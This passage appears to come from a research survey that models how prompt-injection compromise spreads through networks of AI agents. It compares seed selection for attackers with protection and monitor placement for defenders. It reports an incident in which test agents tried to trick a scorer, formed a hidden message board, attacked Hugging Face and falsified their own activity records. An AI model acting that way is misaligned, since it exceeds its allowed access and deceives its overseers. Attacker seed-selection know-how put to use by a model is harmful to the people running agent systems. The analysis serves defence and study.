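Agents may also recover through ordinary contact with clean ones. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, studied a film recommender with 100 user agents and 50 to 200 film agents. In most tests, the attacker controlled a quarter of each group. A language model checked each turn whether the remaining agents' memories contained the attacker's content.

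Contamination rose quickly and then levelled off. Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which recovered agents can immediately be compromised again and contact with clean agents makes recovery more likely. Their agents update their memory after every interaction, so later information can displace the attacker's content. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* instead kept a memory file from one task to the next, which may explain why they didn't recover.

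Recovery of this kind can violate diminishing returns even though agents gain no immunity. Suppose assistant Z reads a file from Y on Monday, and ten other assistants read Z's files on Tuesday and always become compromised if Z is. A bad file from Y compromises a clean Z with probability 0.1, and a clean file from Y corrects a compromised Z with probability 0.5.

| Seeds | Chance that Z is compromised on Tuesday | Expected outbreak size |
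|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Z | 0.5 | 6 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 12 |

Compromising Y adds 2.1 agents when there are no other seeds but 6 when Z is already a seed, because it also removes the colleague who might have corrected Z. Hu and colleagues don't report the two probabilities separately, so their results can't show how common such cases are. They found newer language models harder to contaminate and attribute this partly to better self-correction, which suggests that this kind of recovery could become more important.

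### Gradual persuasion

In some agent systems, the attacker doesn't plant an instruction but argues for a false answer. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* fits such discussions with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which researchers developed to describe how people form opinions in groups. Agent i's belief in the false answer after each round is a weighted average of its first belief s_i, its last belief and its colleagues' last beliefs:

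$$b_i(t+1) = g_i\,s_i + h_i\,b_i(t) + \sum_j p_{ij}\,b_j(t), \qquad g_i + h_i + \sum_j p_{ij} = 1.$$

A compromised agent always holds belief 1. The researchers asked agents to report their beliefs over ten rounds and fitted the weights to these reports. Across six language models and two sets of questions, the fitted model explained 85–98% of the variation in beliefs. When they fitted it only to the early rounds, it still explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three rounds.

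The average belief in this model has diminishing returns. The following argument for this isn't in the paper, but it needs only one new step, which is to treat each weighted average as a lottery. Starting from an agent's belief after the last round, we draw one term of its average, with probability equal to the term's weight. If the term is an initial belief, we stop. Otherwise, we go back one round to the agent drawn and repeat. This produces a trail of agents leading back in time. The trail's value is 1 if it contains a seed, and otherwise it is the initial belief where the trail ends. The agent's belief equals the average value of all possible trails, weighted by their probabilities.

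One can draw all the trails before choosing the seeds. Each seed then covers the trails that pass through it, and covering a trail can only raise that trail's value. The total belief is therefore an average of weighted coverage functions, so it is monotone and submodular, and greedy selection keeps its guarantee. The argument still works if the weights change from round to round on a schedule, so it also applies to time-ordered contacts.

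Greedy selection gives a guarantee to an attacker who wants to raise the average belief in the false answer, but not to one who wants to increase the number of agents who give it. If an agent switches its answer only when its belief passes a fixed level, such as 0.5, the first compromised colleagues may leave its answer unchanged until one more makes it switch, as in other models with fixed thresholds.

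Trust scores can also make influence depend on which agents are compromised. In one defence from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the system's owner scored agents on questions with known answers and told the other agents how far to trust them. On the model Qwen3-235B, this cut the attacker's success rate from 22% to 3%. When the attacker answered honestly during the scoring and began to mislead only afterwards, its success rate rose to 61%, but continued random checks brought it down to 8%.

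Continued checks of this kind could act much like recovery. An agent compromised early may have lost its colleagues' trust before an important discussion, while one compromised just before the discussion still has it. The proof for gradual persuasion assumes weights that don't depend on the seeds, so it doesn't cover this defence.

### Compromising the centre or the edge

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* also tested where an attacker does the most damage. Groups of six agents, one of them malicious, discussed questions for ten rounds. The attack's success rate is the share of agents that switched from a right to a wrong answer, counting only questions that all the honest agents ended up getting right without an attacker.

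| Position of the malicious agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 65% |
| Network in which all agents talk to one another | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 24% |

The opinion model predicts this order. Suppose each honest agent gives its own first belief as much weight as its colleagues' beliefs combined, and treats all colleagues alike. The attacker's long-run share in the group's average belief is then 58% at the centre of a six-agent star, 31% in the fully connected network and 23% at the edge of the star. These shares are close to the measured rates, but they are a different quantity, so the match is partly luck.

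With 30 agents, the same formulas give 52%, 7% and 4%. A larger group therefore protects well against an attacker at the edge but hardly at all against one at the centre. In the experiments, which used four to eight agents, adding honest agents also generally reduced the attacker's success, but not enough to offset the advantage of the central position.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, ran a more extreme test with seven agents, six of which were faulty. They used two star networks, one with the reliable agent at the centre and the other with it at the edge.

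| Task | Reliable agent | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judgements | Centre | 34% | 94% |
| Safety judgements | Edge | 23% | 34% |
| Mathematics | Centre | 64% | 87% |
| Mathematics | Edge | 71% | 74% |

In a star network, a reliable agent at the centre corrected most of the others, while one at the edge had little effect. But Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. The faulty agents were weaker language models that made more mistakes, so the experiment shows how answers spread through a star but is weaker evidence about agents that carry an attacker's instructions.

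Position had a different effect in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Among assistants with at least five turns, 93% of those whose files many others read became compromised, compared with 92% of those with fewer readers. Well-connected assistants were compromised earlier, mainly because their turns came earlier in the schedule. But position affected how far the compromise spread from an assistant. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run, and two of them were seeds.

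In the film recommender, the type of agent through which content entered also affected how it spread. Content that entered through film agents reached users directly and then spread back to other films, while content that entered through user agents reached films but did not spread easily to more users. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so the entry point may not explain the whole difference.

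The star experiments with a single attacker do not test the hardest part of seed selection, judging how much a second well-connected agent's reach would overlap with the first's.

### Predicting outbreaks from the network alone

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tested nine simple network measures on the small settings and found almost no correlation between any of them and the share of compromised assistants. The measures included group size, average number of contacts and the length of the longest of the shortest time-ordered paths from the seed. Across all four models, the correlations stayed between −0.05 and +0.07. A defender would need fewer experiments if a few such measures could predict how far a compromise would spread.

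The results also differed between models. With GPT-OSS-120B, the compromise spread further in larger and better-connected groups, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it spread less where assistants had more partners. The researchers made many comparisons, so they give these differences little weight.

The choice of seed may still matter despite the weak correlations. The settings were all random connected networks of similar density, and the researchers made sure that the seed could reach every assistant in time order. This excluded the cases in which network measures should help most, such as a seed whose contacts all come too early. They also compared different settings rather than different seeds in the same setting.

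Hu and colleagues tested a more specific predictor. For user agents, if the attacker controls a share a of the film agents and each user meets k of them per turn, the predicted level of contamination is

$$R_U = \frac{1-(1-a)^k}{(1-a)\,k\,c + r},$$

where c measures recovery through contact with clean agents and r measures other recovery. The numerator is the chance of meeting at least one attacker. With a = 0.25, it rises from 25% at k = 1 to 58% at k = 3, but the recovery term with k in the denominator triples. With r = 0, the predicted level would therefore fall by about a quarter, so more contacts can help either side.

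The formula's predictions were better for some attacks and groups of agents than for others, even though Hu and colleagues fitted c and r separately to each attack and group. They suspect that the formula is too simple because it counts only direct contact with the original attackers and ignores agents that those attackers compromised. This omission is serious for seed selection, because a seed's value depends largely on what happens after the first step. The settings where contamination grew fastest at first also didn't always end with the most contamination, so a single score can't rank settings by both early growth and final contamination.

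A rough threshold may still be useful as a warning. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, calculate from published attack success rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even if all ten run on the most resistant model in one benchmark. This requires each reader to have more than a 10% chance of being compromised and then to write to a similar channel. The calculation addresses whether an outbreak can grow, but does not show which agents would make the worst seeds.

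Nobody seems to have run greedy selection on time-ordered contacts between AI agents. The fixed schedules in *Share-Borne AI Virus* would make such a test possible, but running real agents for every candidate would be expensive. Choosing three seeds from 30 assistants takes 87 evaluations. With 20 runs per evaluation and about 190 tasks per run, that is about 330,000 tasks.

A test could use fewer agent runs by first simulating outbreaks on the recorded schedule, with the measured rates of reading and writing infected files, and choosing seeds greedily in the simulation. It would then run real agents only from those seeds and from random ones. With 20 runs for each of the two sets, this would take about 7,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna with a deadline at step 20 would be a good first case, because random seeds compromised only 28% of assistants by then.

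## Records from deployed agents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulates outbreaks in which every contact is fixed in advance and nobody tries to clean up the compromised assistants. Records from real systems can show who contacted whom, how long clean-up takes and whether contacts change once an outbreak begins. An unusually detailed record comes from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Customers were not using these agents, but the agents ran on real infrastructure and nobody scripted their contacts.

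The agents' contacts changed in ways that the theorems don't cover. We can learn less from the incident about which agents would do the most damage as seeds, because nobody chose the seeds.

### An outbreak without an attacker

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service for software packages. About 700 later joined the attack.

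Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI states in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to take part. A diagram of connections would not show either difference.

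One agent left the first message on the main board late on July 8, asking for help with its impossible task. No outsider had planted instructions or chosen seeds. Joining the attack is the closest equivalent to compromise, and that goal arose among the agents themselves. Wu and colleagues call this kind of spontaneous start a mutation.

The July incident was a single outbreak, and nobody varied its starting point, so it can't show how much a second seed would have added or whether a careful attacker could have done more damage.

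### Messages, actions and agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between July 9 and July 13. Fortune (2026) reported that most of these actions failed. Hugging Face could not tell from its side how many agents were involved.

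A separate record comes from a public wiki that agents also used as a message board. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its history that found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Only one of the counts below is close to an outbreak size.

| Count | Number | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agents launched in the tests | tens of thousands | how many could have found the board |
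| Agents on the board | about 1,200 | how many joined the attack |
| Messages and files on the board | over 70,000 | how many agents acted on them |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | how long each took part |
| Recovered actions against Hugging Face | about 17,600 | how many agents were behind them |
| Posts on the public wiki | about 18,000 | how many agents wrote, read or followed them |

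Even the figure of 700 depends on what counts as taking part. METR used a language model to search the transcripts and counted agents that did clearly related work, such as looking for exposed credentials. Some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

Exposure counts can be misleading even when the chance of compromise is known. Suppose a monitoring tool records 500 occasions on which an assistant opened a poisoned message, each with a 10% chance of compromising an assistant that wasn't already compromised. On average, about 50 assistants would be compromised if 500 opened one message each, but only about 22 if 25 opened 20 each. Neither figure includes any others that the compromised assistants would go on to compromise.

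That chance is unknown for the July incident. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but would be only 3.5% of all agents if OpenAI launched 20,000. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, but it would be a mistake to use 90% as the transmission probability λ. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, and most had the same goal. METR analysed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found an interest in the scorer in 97, but a direct assignment or division of labour in only 25. Agents already seeking the information may have needed only to learn that they could get it. An assistant with no such interest might ignore the same message.

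The growth of the board doesn't give a reproduction number either, because part of it came from new arrivals. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted, and within six hours, 76. Many more joined on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI launched further batches.

METR's data could support a better estimate, because the investigators traced important messages from writers to readers and reconstructed when each action happened. In a test on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of errors were below five minutes, although one was about nine hours. That is accurate enough to divide most of the record into hourly layers. But the tracing counted a message as read only if the reader did something significant with it. If 100 agents read a message and 10 act on it, λ is 0.1, but the record would contain only the 10 successes.

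### Which agents had the most influence

Influence on the board was very unequal. One agent, a coordinator, sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator, some of it through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 15% to 50%.

This coordinator was not one of the main organizers of the July 11 attack, although an analyst looking for the most dangerous agent on July 9 would probably have picked it. The attack grew out of the work of a different agent, which found working credentials on July 10 and a way to extract files the next morning. Past contacts would have been a poor guide to where this attack started, though an attacker who plants the instructions doesn't have to wait for an agent to discover anything.

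A shared board also reduces the value of choosing seeds carefully. Suppose 30 assistants all read the same board, and a poisoned post eventually compromises each clean reader with probability 0.9, however many copies of the post there are. One seed leads to 1 + 0.9 × 29 = 27.1 compromised assistants on average, and two lead to 2 + 0.9 × 28 = 27.2. The second seed adds only 0.1, whichever assistant it is. Diminishing returns hold here, but greedy selection can do almost no better than random choice.

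The content of a post also mattered. At least three agents apparently found ways to falsify parts of their own activity records before another agent's method spread widely. METR isn't sure why the earlier methods didn't spread. Their inventors may never have posted a version that others could easily use, or the reconstructed times may be wrong. Differences in content should matter less in a planned attack, because the attacker can give every seed the same effective instructions.

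The board may also have made agents more willing to join as others did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued, giving as its reasons that the task was impossible and that it saw "peers doing it". If each new participant makes the next agent more likely to join, returns can increase instead of diminish. One agent's reasoning doesn't show how common this was.

### How long the channels lasted

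Agents first used the package service to exchange messages in May, during training. On June 27, a monitoring alert led OpenAI's responders to an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Heavy agent traffic brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day, and switching to a fresh copy on July 6 erased the messages. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the evening of July 8 agents had set up new channels.

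This resembles clearing without immunity, except that OpenAI cleared the channel and new agents rebuilt it. OpenAI reports that it trained the main research model while the earlier board existed. Deleting the messages therefore did not remove the model's tendency to look for such channels.

The next clean-up took longer. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, but OpenAI's responders didn't disable the 311 repositories used for messages until July 20, after an alert the day before. By then, the main board had existed for about 11 days. Simulations could use this real delay, but it doesn't fit a recovery probability μ that applies to each agent separately, because closing the channel affected all its users at once.

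A sudden drop in activity can also look like recovery. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Counting these agents as having corrected themselves would greatly overstate μ.

Some agents may have left too early to join the attack because other agents on the board recruited them for experiments that were likely to crash or end the recruits' runs. In the five minutes before a warning to stop one such experiment, seven agents stopped running, more than in any other five-minute period of the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

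If it was, an agent that reached the board on July 9 could be gone before the attack began on July 11, while one that arrived later could still take part. This kind of blocking breaks the guarantee in models with recovery and immunity. Its effect here was probably small, because the recruiters mostly looked for agents that were near the end of their runs.

Files that the agents left behind remained after their runs ended. On July 19, agents running on a different model found these files and used them to regain access to the package service. A model of this outbreak must therefore keep an agent's files in place when its run ends.

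### When an outbreak creates and removes contacts

The agents had no contacts with one another on the intended network. Any calculation based on that network would have given an expected outbreak size equal to the number of seeds, whichever agents an attacker chose, and would have missed all of the spread that occurred.

Other test systems may have similar gaps. Wu and colleagues examined 14 deployments described in public code repositories. They could pass information between two supposedly separate environments under one tool's default settings, but another tool's defaults blocked the transfer they tried. These results show where contacts are possible, but not how often agents would find or use them.

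They also consider whether agents converged on one board because a hidden channel told them where to look, because they found it independently, or because common inputs led them to it. The transcripts better support the last two explanations. Agents noticed traces of one another's activity in the package service, and the agent that started the main board didn't know that another board had already existed for about five hours.

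The board's users kept changing how they communicated. The first personal mailbox, set up on July 9, never received a message. Another agent reintroduced the idea the next day, and it spread. By July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. During the attack, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and began exchanging information about Hugging Face.

The proofs for time-ordered contacts compare different seed sets on the same sequence of layers. If the seeds affect which contacts occur, adding a seed also changes the network. Suppose only assistant P can create a shared folder, and only assistant Q can give 20 other assistants access to it. P or Q alone compromises no other assistant, but together they compromise all 20, for an outbreak of 22. Q adds 1 to the outbreak when there are no other seeds and 21 when P is already a seed, so submodularity fails even with permanent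 infection.

Contacts can also disappear because an outbreak grows. Suppose assistant A compromises two others a day through a shared service for five days, so the outbreak reaches 11 assistants, including A. If a second seed, B, is added, it compromises two more on the first day but generates so much traffic that the service goes down that evening. The outbreak stops at 6, so adding B lowers the total by 5. The outage on July 4 shows that agents' own activity can trigger a shutdown, although nobody knows how far that outbreak would have spread otherwise.

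The guarantee still holds when infection changes agents' contacts in certain ways. Suppose infection is permanent and each compromised agent opens new contacts in a way that doesn't depend on which others are compromised. We can then draw in advance the contacts that each agent would open after its compromise. If being compromised earlier never removes or delays any of an agent's contacts, the outbreak is still the union of the outbreaks from the individual seeds.

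A board that any one agent can open may meet this condition, but channels that require several agents to cooperate do not, and neither do shutdowns that depend on total activity. METR's record includes cases where agents did together what they probably couldn't have done alone, so a defender can't assume that each additional compromised agent matters less than the one before.

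## Using the analysis to decide which agents to protect

The agents from which a compromise would spread furthest are often the wrong ones to protect. An attacker looks for agents that can reach many others, because each seeded agent becomes a new source. Protecting an agent removes the paths that run through it, so its value to a defender depends on how many agents the compromise could then no longer reach.

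### Two teams and the assistant between them

Suppose a company has 25 assistants, split into two teams of 12 and one assistant, L, that links them. In each team, one assistant is the hub, and the other 11 read its files. L reads both hubs' files, and five non-hub assistants in each team read L's files. There are no other contacts, and every infected file compromises its readers.

A compromise that starts at a hub spreads to its 11 teammates, L, and five assistants in the other team, for a total of 18 agents counting the hub itself. One that starts at L reaches only 11, so a hub is the best single seed. But if the defender protects one hub, the attacker can start at the other and still compromise 18 agents. Protecting L instead limits the attacker to one team.

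| Protected agent | Largest outbreak from one seed | Largest outbreak from two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 25 |
| L | 12 | 24 |
| One hub | 18 | 19 |

The best agent to protect changes when the attacker can choose two seeds. Seeding both hubs compromises both teams without L, so protecting L saves only L itself, and protecting a hub is much better. A defender therefore needs some estimate of how many seeds the attacker can choose before deciding which agents to protect.

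Removing L would also stop its useful work, so the defender could instead harden it by screening the files it reads. If screening stops half of the compromises of L, the outbreak from one hub averages 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 15.

Good seeds and good agents to protect also differ in real networks. Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, studied 51 real networks under one-shot transmission. They looked for the nodes whose removal best breaks a network into small pieces, then used those nodes as seeds. The outbreaks were far smaller than with greedily chosen seeds, and often smaller than with the same number of random seeds. The best seeds also depended on the transmission probability, so a network diagram alone isn't enough to identify them.

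*Three faces of node importance in network epidemiology* (Holme, 2017) compares the best seeds, the best nodes to vaccinate and the best places to detect an outbreak early, using exact calculations for all connected networks of three to seven nodes. These can be three different nodes in a network of only seven. When two nodes are chosen for each purpose, the three pairs can have no node in common in a network of only six. The best seeds and the best nodes to vaccinate differed most. All three choices were more alike at low infection rates, when most outbreaks die out near their source. However, Holme assumed that the outbreak to be stopped starts at a random node, whereas an attacker would choose a more damaging one.

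### Guarantees for the defender

Suppose the defender already knows the seeds S and can remove a limited set D of agents or contacts. The aim is to maximize the number of agents saved,

$$r_S(D) = f(S) - f(S \mid D),$$

where f(S | D) is the expected outbreak size after the removal. Greedy selection has guarantees for this problem and some related ones, but each depends on the spreading model.

| What the defender chooses | Spreading model | Contacts | Guaranteed share of the best result |
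|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only, or contacts only, to remove | Linear threshold | Fixed | 1 − 1/e − ε |
| Agents and contacts to remove, with separate budgets | Linear threshold | Fixed | 1/2 − ε |
| Agents that start spreading a correction, with a deadline | One-shot | Fixed | 1 − 1/e |
| Agents to monitor | Any | Fixed or time-ordered | 1 − 1/e |

For blocking, these guarantees are shares of the most agents that could be saved, so they don't tightly limit the outbreak that remains. If the best removal would cut an outbreak from 20 agents to 1, it would save 19. Saving 63% of that number still leaves about 8 agents compromised.

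### Removing agents and contacts

*Scalable Adversarial Attack Algorithms on Influence Maximization* (Sun, Rui and Chen, 2023) proved the two guarantees for removal. Each agent in the linear threshold model can pick at most one incoming connection in advance, so at most one path leads from the seeds to any agent. Removing an agent or a contact saves every agent whose path runs through it, and several removals save the union of these groups. This is again a coverage problem, so removals have diminishing returns. The guarantee drops to one half with separate budgets because greedy selection has a weaker general guarantee when each type of removal has its own quota.

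The proof doesn't work for one-shot transmission, even on a fixed network. Suppose a seed compromises assistants P and Q, the payroll assistant reads files from both, and 20 other agents read payroll's files. If transmission is certain, protecting P saves only P, because Q still compromises payroll. Protecting Q as well saves another 22 agents. In the linear threshold model, if payroll gives P and Q a weight of 1/2 each and every other reader gives its only source a weight of 1, each protection saves 11.5 agents on average. So under one-shot transmission, the defender's returns from protection can increase even when the attacker's returns from seeds diminish.

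The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* seem closer to one-shot transmission, since one infected file was usually enough to compromise an uninfected assistant that read it. A defender of such a system should evaluate groups of protections, because two that seem useless separately may together block every route to an important agent.

Sun and colleagues prove their result only for fixed networks. The argument still works for protecting agents when contacts are time-ordered, provided influence accumulates, because each agent can again pick at most one colleague in advance. It doesn't work for cancelling individual contacts. For example, if an assistant meets the colleague it picked on both Monday and Tuesday, cancelling only one meeting may save nobody, while cancelling both saves the assistant.

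A more serious limitation is that the attacker may choose new seeds after seeing which agents are protected. In the company with two teams, protecting L limits a single seed to 12 agents. Protecting one hub as well doesn't lower that number, because the attacker can use the other hub, but protecting both hubs lowers it to 1. Protecting the second hub therefore lowers the worst case by 11 agents, after protecting the first didn't lower it at all. This means the reduction in the worst case isn't submodular, so the greedy guarantee doesn't carry over to the game that Jia and colleagues describe.

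Saving the most agents overall may also leave one department almost unprotected. *Scalable Fair Influence Blocking Maximization via Approximately Monotonic Submodular Optimization* (Fang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the objective that rewards spreading protection across groups in proportion to their exposure. The new objective is only approximately submodular, so greedy selection is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e of the best value, minus an error term. The result assumes a fixed network and the linear threshold model.

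### Spreading a correction before a deadline

A defender can also try to reach agents with a correction before the compromise arrives. *Time-Critical Adversarial Influence Blocking Maximization* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem under one-shot transmission, counting only agents that the compromise would have reached by a deadline. Each agent keeps whichever message reaches it first. The number of agents saved is submodular whether ties go to the correction, to the compromise or to the message with the higher priority in a fixed order.

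In the proof, the correction and the attacker's message travel along the same live edges. A starting point for the correction saves an agent if it is closer to that agent than any of the attacker's seeds, and the tie rule decides equal distances. Several starting points together save every agent that at least one of them would save alone. Applying this to AI agents assumes that they pass on a warning as readily as a compromise, which may not be true.

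The deadline brings time into the model, but the contacts themselves stay fixed. With time-ordered contacts, submodularity can fail even if both messages are permanent and always transmit. Suppose A and B can start a correction, S is the attacker's seed, and ties go to the compromise:

- Day 1: A meets U, and B meets V.
- Day 2: S meets U and V.
- Day 3: U and V both meet W.

Starting the correction at A saves U but not W, because V is compromised and W receives both messages on day 3. Starting it at B alone saves only V. Starting it at both saves U, V and W, so B saves one agent on its own but adds two when A is already chosen. On a fixed network, a correction that reached V before the compromise would also reach W first. Here V has to wait until day 3 to pass it on, so the correction can reach V first without reaching W first.

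### Where to place monitors

Monitors detect an outbreak without changing its course, which makes their guarantee much more robust. Leskovec and colleagues studied this problem in 2007. Stanford's *Outbreak Detection in Networks* describes three ways to measure the harm π_i(t) if the defender detects outbreak i at time t. It can be the time until detection, the number of agents compromised by then, or simply 1 if detection never happens and 0 if it does. The value of a set of monitors M is the average harm it prevents:

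$$F(M) = \sum_i p_i\,\big[\pi_i(\infty) - \pi_i(T_i(M))\big],$$

where p_i is the probability of outbreak i and T_i(M) is the first time it reaches any monitor in M.

Suppose an outbreak would eventually compromise 30 assistants. It reaches the scheduling assistant when 2 are compromised and the finance assistant when 8 are. If detection stops the outbreak at once, a monitor on scheduling alone prevents 28 compromises. If finance already has a monitor, which prevents 22, adding one on scheduling prevents only 6 more. A larger set of monitors detects each outbreak at least as early as a smaller one, so it leaves fewer compromises for a new monitor to prevent.

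This argument depends only on when each outbreak reaches each agent, so it holds for time-ordered contacts and for recovery with immunity, where the attacker's spread function isn't submodular. Leskovec (2017) describes using records of past outbreaks, such as the spread of information between blogs, to choose monitors. A defender of AI agents could use simulated outbreaks in the same way.

The guarantee covers the average over a fixed set of outbreaks. If the attacker can see the monitors and start elsewhere, the defender cares about the worst outbreak instead. When two possible outbreaks each need a different monitor, the first monitor doesn't improve the worst case, but adding the second does. A defender could keep the monitors' locations secret, or include many starting points among the simulated outbreaks.

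### How clean-up affects the estimates

Fast clean-up can stop an outbreak even if the defender doesn't choose which agents to protect. But if cleaned agents become immune, greedy selection loses its guarantee and can make clean-up look far more effective than it is. In the constructed 111-agent network, the outbreak found by greedy selection falls from 111 agents under permanent infection to 11 under one-shot transmission, while the largest possible outbreak falls only from 111 to 105. A defender who compared the greedy results would conclude that clean-up saves 100 agents in the worst case, when it actually saves 6.

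Such large errors are probably rare, since greedy selection averaged at least 97% of the best result in simulations by Erkol and colleagues. The cap from a model without immunity also remains valid. Losing the guarantee makes the attacker's best result harder to calculate but doesn't increase it, so it is no reason to clean up less.

### Defences for AI agents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* describes several defences but reports test results for only one, a classifier that checks whether an instruction about to enter an agent's memory seems to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack. It also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions (17%), though with so few examples the true rate could be from about 7% to 36%.

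These figures measure detection, not how much the classifier would shrink an outbreak. The attackers also hadn't designed their instructions to evade it. If a later attack got past the classifier half the time, the transmission probability would halve. That might stop an outbreak on a resistant model but only slow it on one where nearly every exposure succeeds.

The paper also proposes limiting which outside services assistants can contact, or asking users to confirm uploads to new destinations. It doesn't test these controls directly, but the attack still spread to some assistants without its outside service, so blocking that service would not be enough on its own. Clearing memories would not be enough either if infected files stayed in circulation.

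Another proposal is to screen the most widely shared files first. This is promising because a small share of agents caused most of the transmissions. In one run, a single file directly compromised 14 assistants, and 22 of the 30 compromises traced back to it. But screening that file might have protected far fewer than 22 assistants. The schedules gave the compromise more than one route to every assistant and, as with P and Q, blocking one route may achieve little while another stays open.

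The paper doesn't test this proposal, but its fixed schedules would allow a direct test. Researchers could rerun the same schedule while screening the ten most widely read files, then again with ten random ones. They could also screen ten files that link otherwise separate groups, which would show whether those files are more worth protecting than the most widely read ones.
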